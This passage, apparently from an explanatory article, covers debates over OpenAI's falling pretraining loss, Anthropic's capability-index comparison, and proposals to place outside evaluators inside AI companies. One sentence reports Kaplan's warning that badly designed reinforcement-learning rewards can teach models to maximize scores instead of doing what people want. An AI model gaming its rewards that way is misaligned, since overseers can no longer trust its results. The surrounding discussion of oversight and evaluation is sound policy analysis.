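The cause of the change matters more than its size. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although it says AI has contributed meaningfully to designing its latest models. A forum user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. If so, the rapid fall should end when OpenAI has used up this backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph comes from OpenAI's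 method of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi considers this possible but unlikely.

The loss also does not reflect any improvement from later training. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's capabilities index.

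| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anyone watching only the loss would also have missed the acceleration that reasoning models brought in 2024. Kaplan warns that a limit might push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to maximize their scores instead of doing what people want.

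Pretraining loss is still a useful addition, because it should keep changing after models have mastered today's benchmarks. Companies can also compare their results if they use the same text and divide it in the same way. Microsoft did this with OpenAI's test data and reported 0.819 for one of its models. But even the best possible model can't predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the loss started falling more slowly, that could mean either that research was stalling or that models were approaching this limit.

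Raschka asks for the same graph plotted against training compute, which would be the most useful addition for the dispute about an explosion. If loss kept falling faster than compute could explain, research would have to be the cause. Outsiders would then need to know how much of that research AI had done.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could find this out if companies gave them enough access. Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside the leading companies, and Altman supported giving them access similar to what employees have, according to ETV Bharat. Evaluators could then see training compute, failed experiments and decisions about large training runs, and interview the people who made those decisions. They could also check whether a promised pause had happened.

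Of the three proposals, this one could best distinguish between the views, particularly if evaluators worked at several companies. nostalgebraist suggests that a change in training methods sped up OpenAI and Anthropic once each. Evaluators could test this by checking whether both companies later sped up again without a new method or more compute.

Access alone would not settle the public dispute. METR already had a great deal of access but could publish only part of what it learned. Companies would also have to let evaluators publish a few agreed figures, such as the growth of research compute and the time between model generations, even when the figures were inconvenient.
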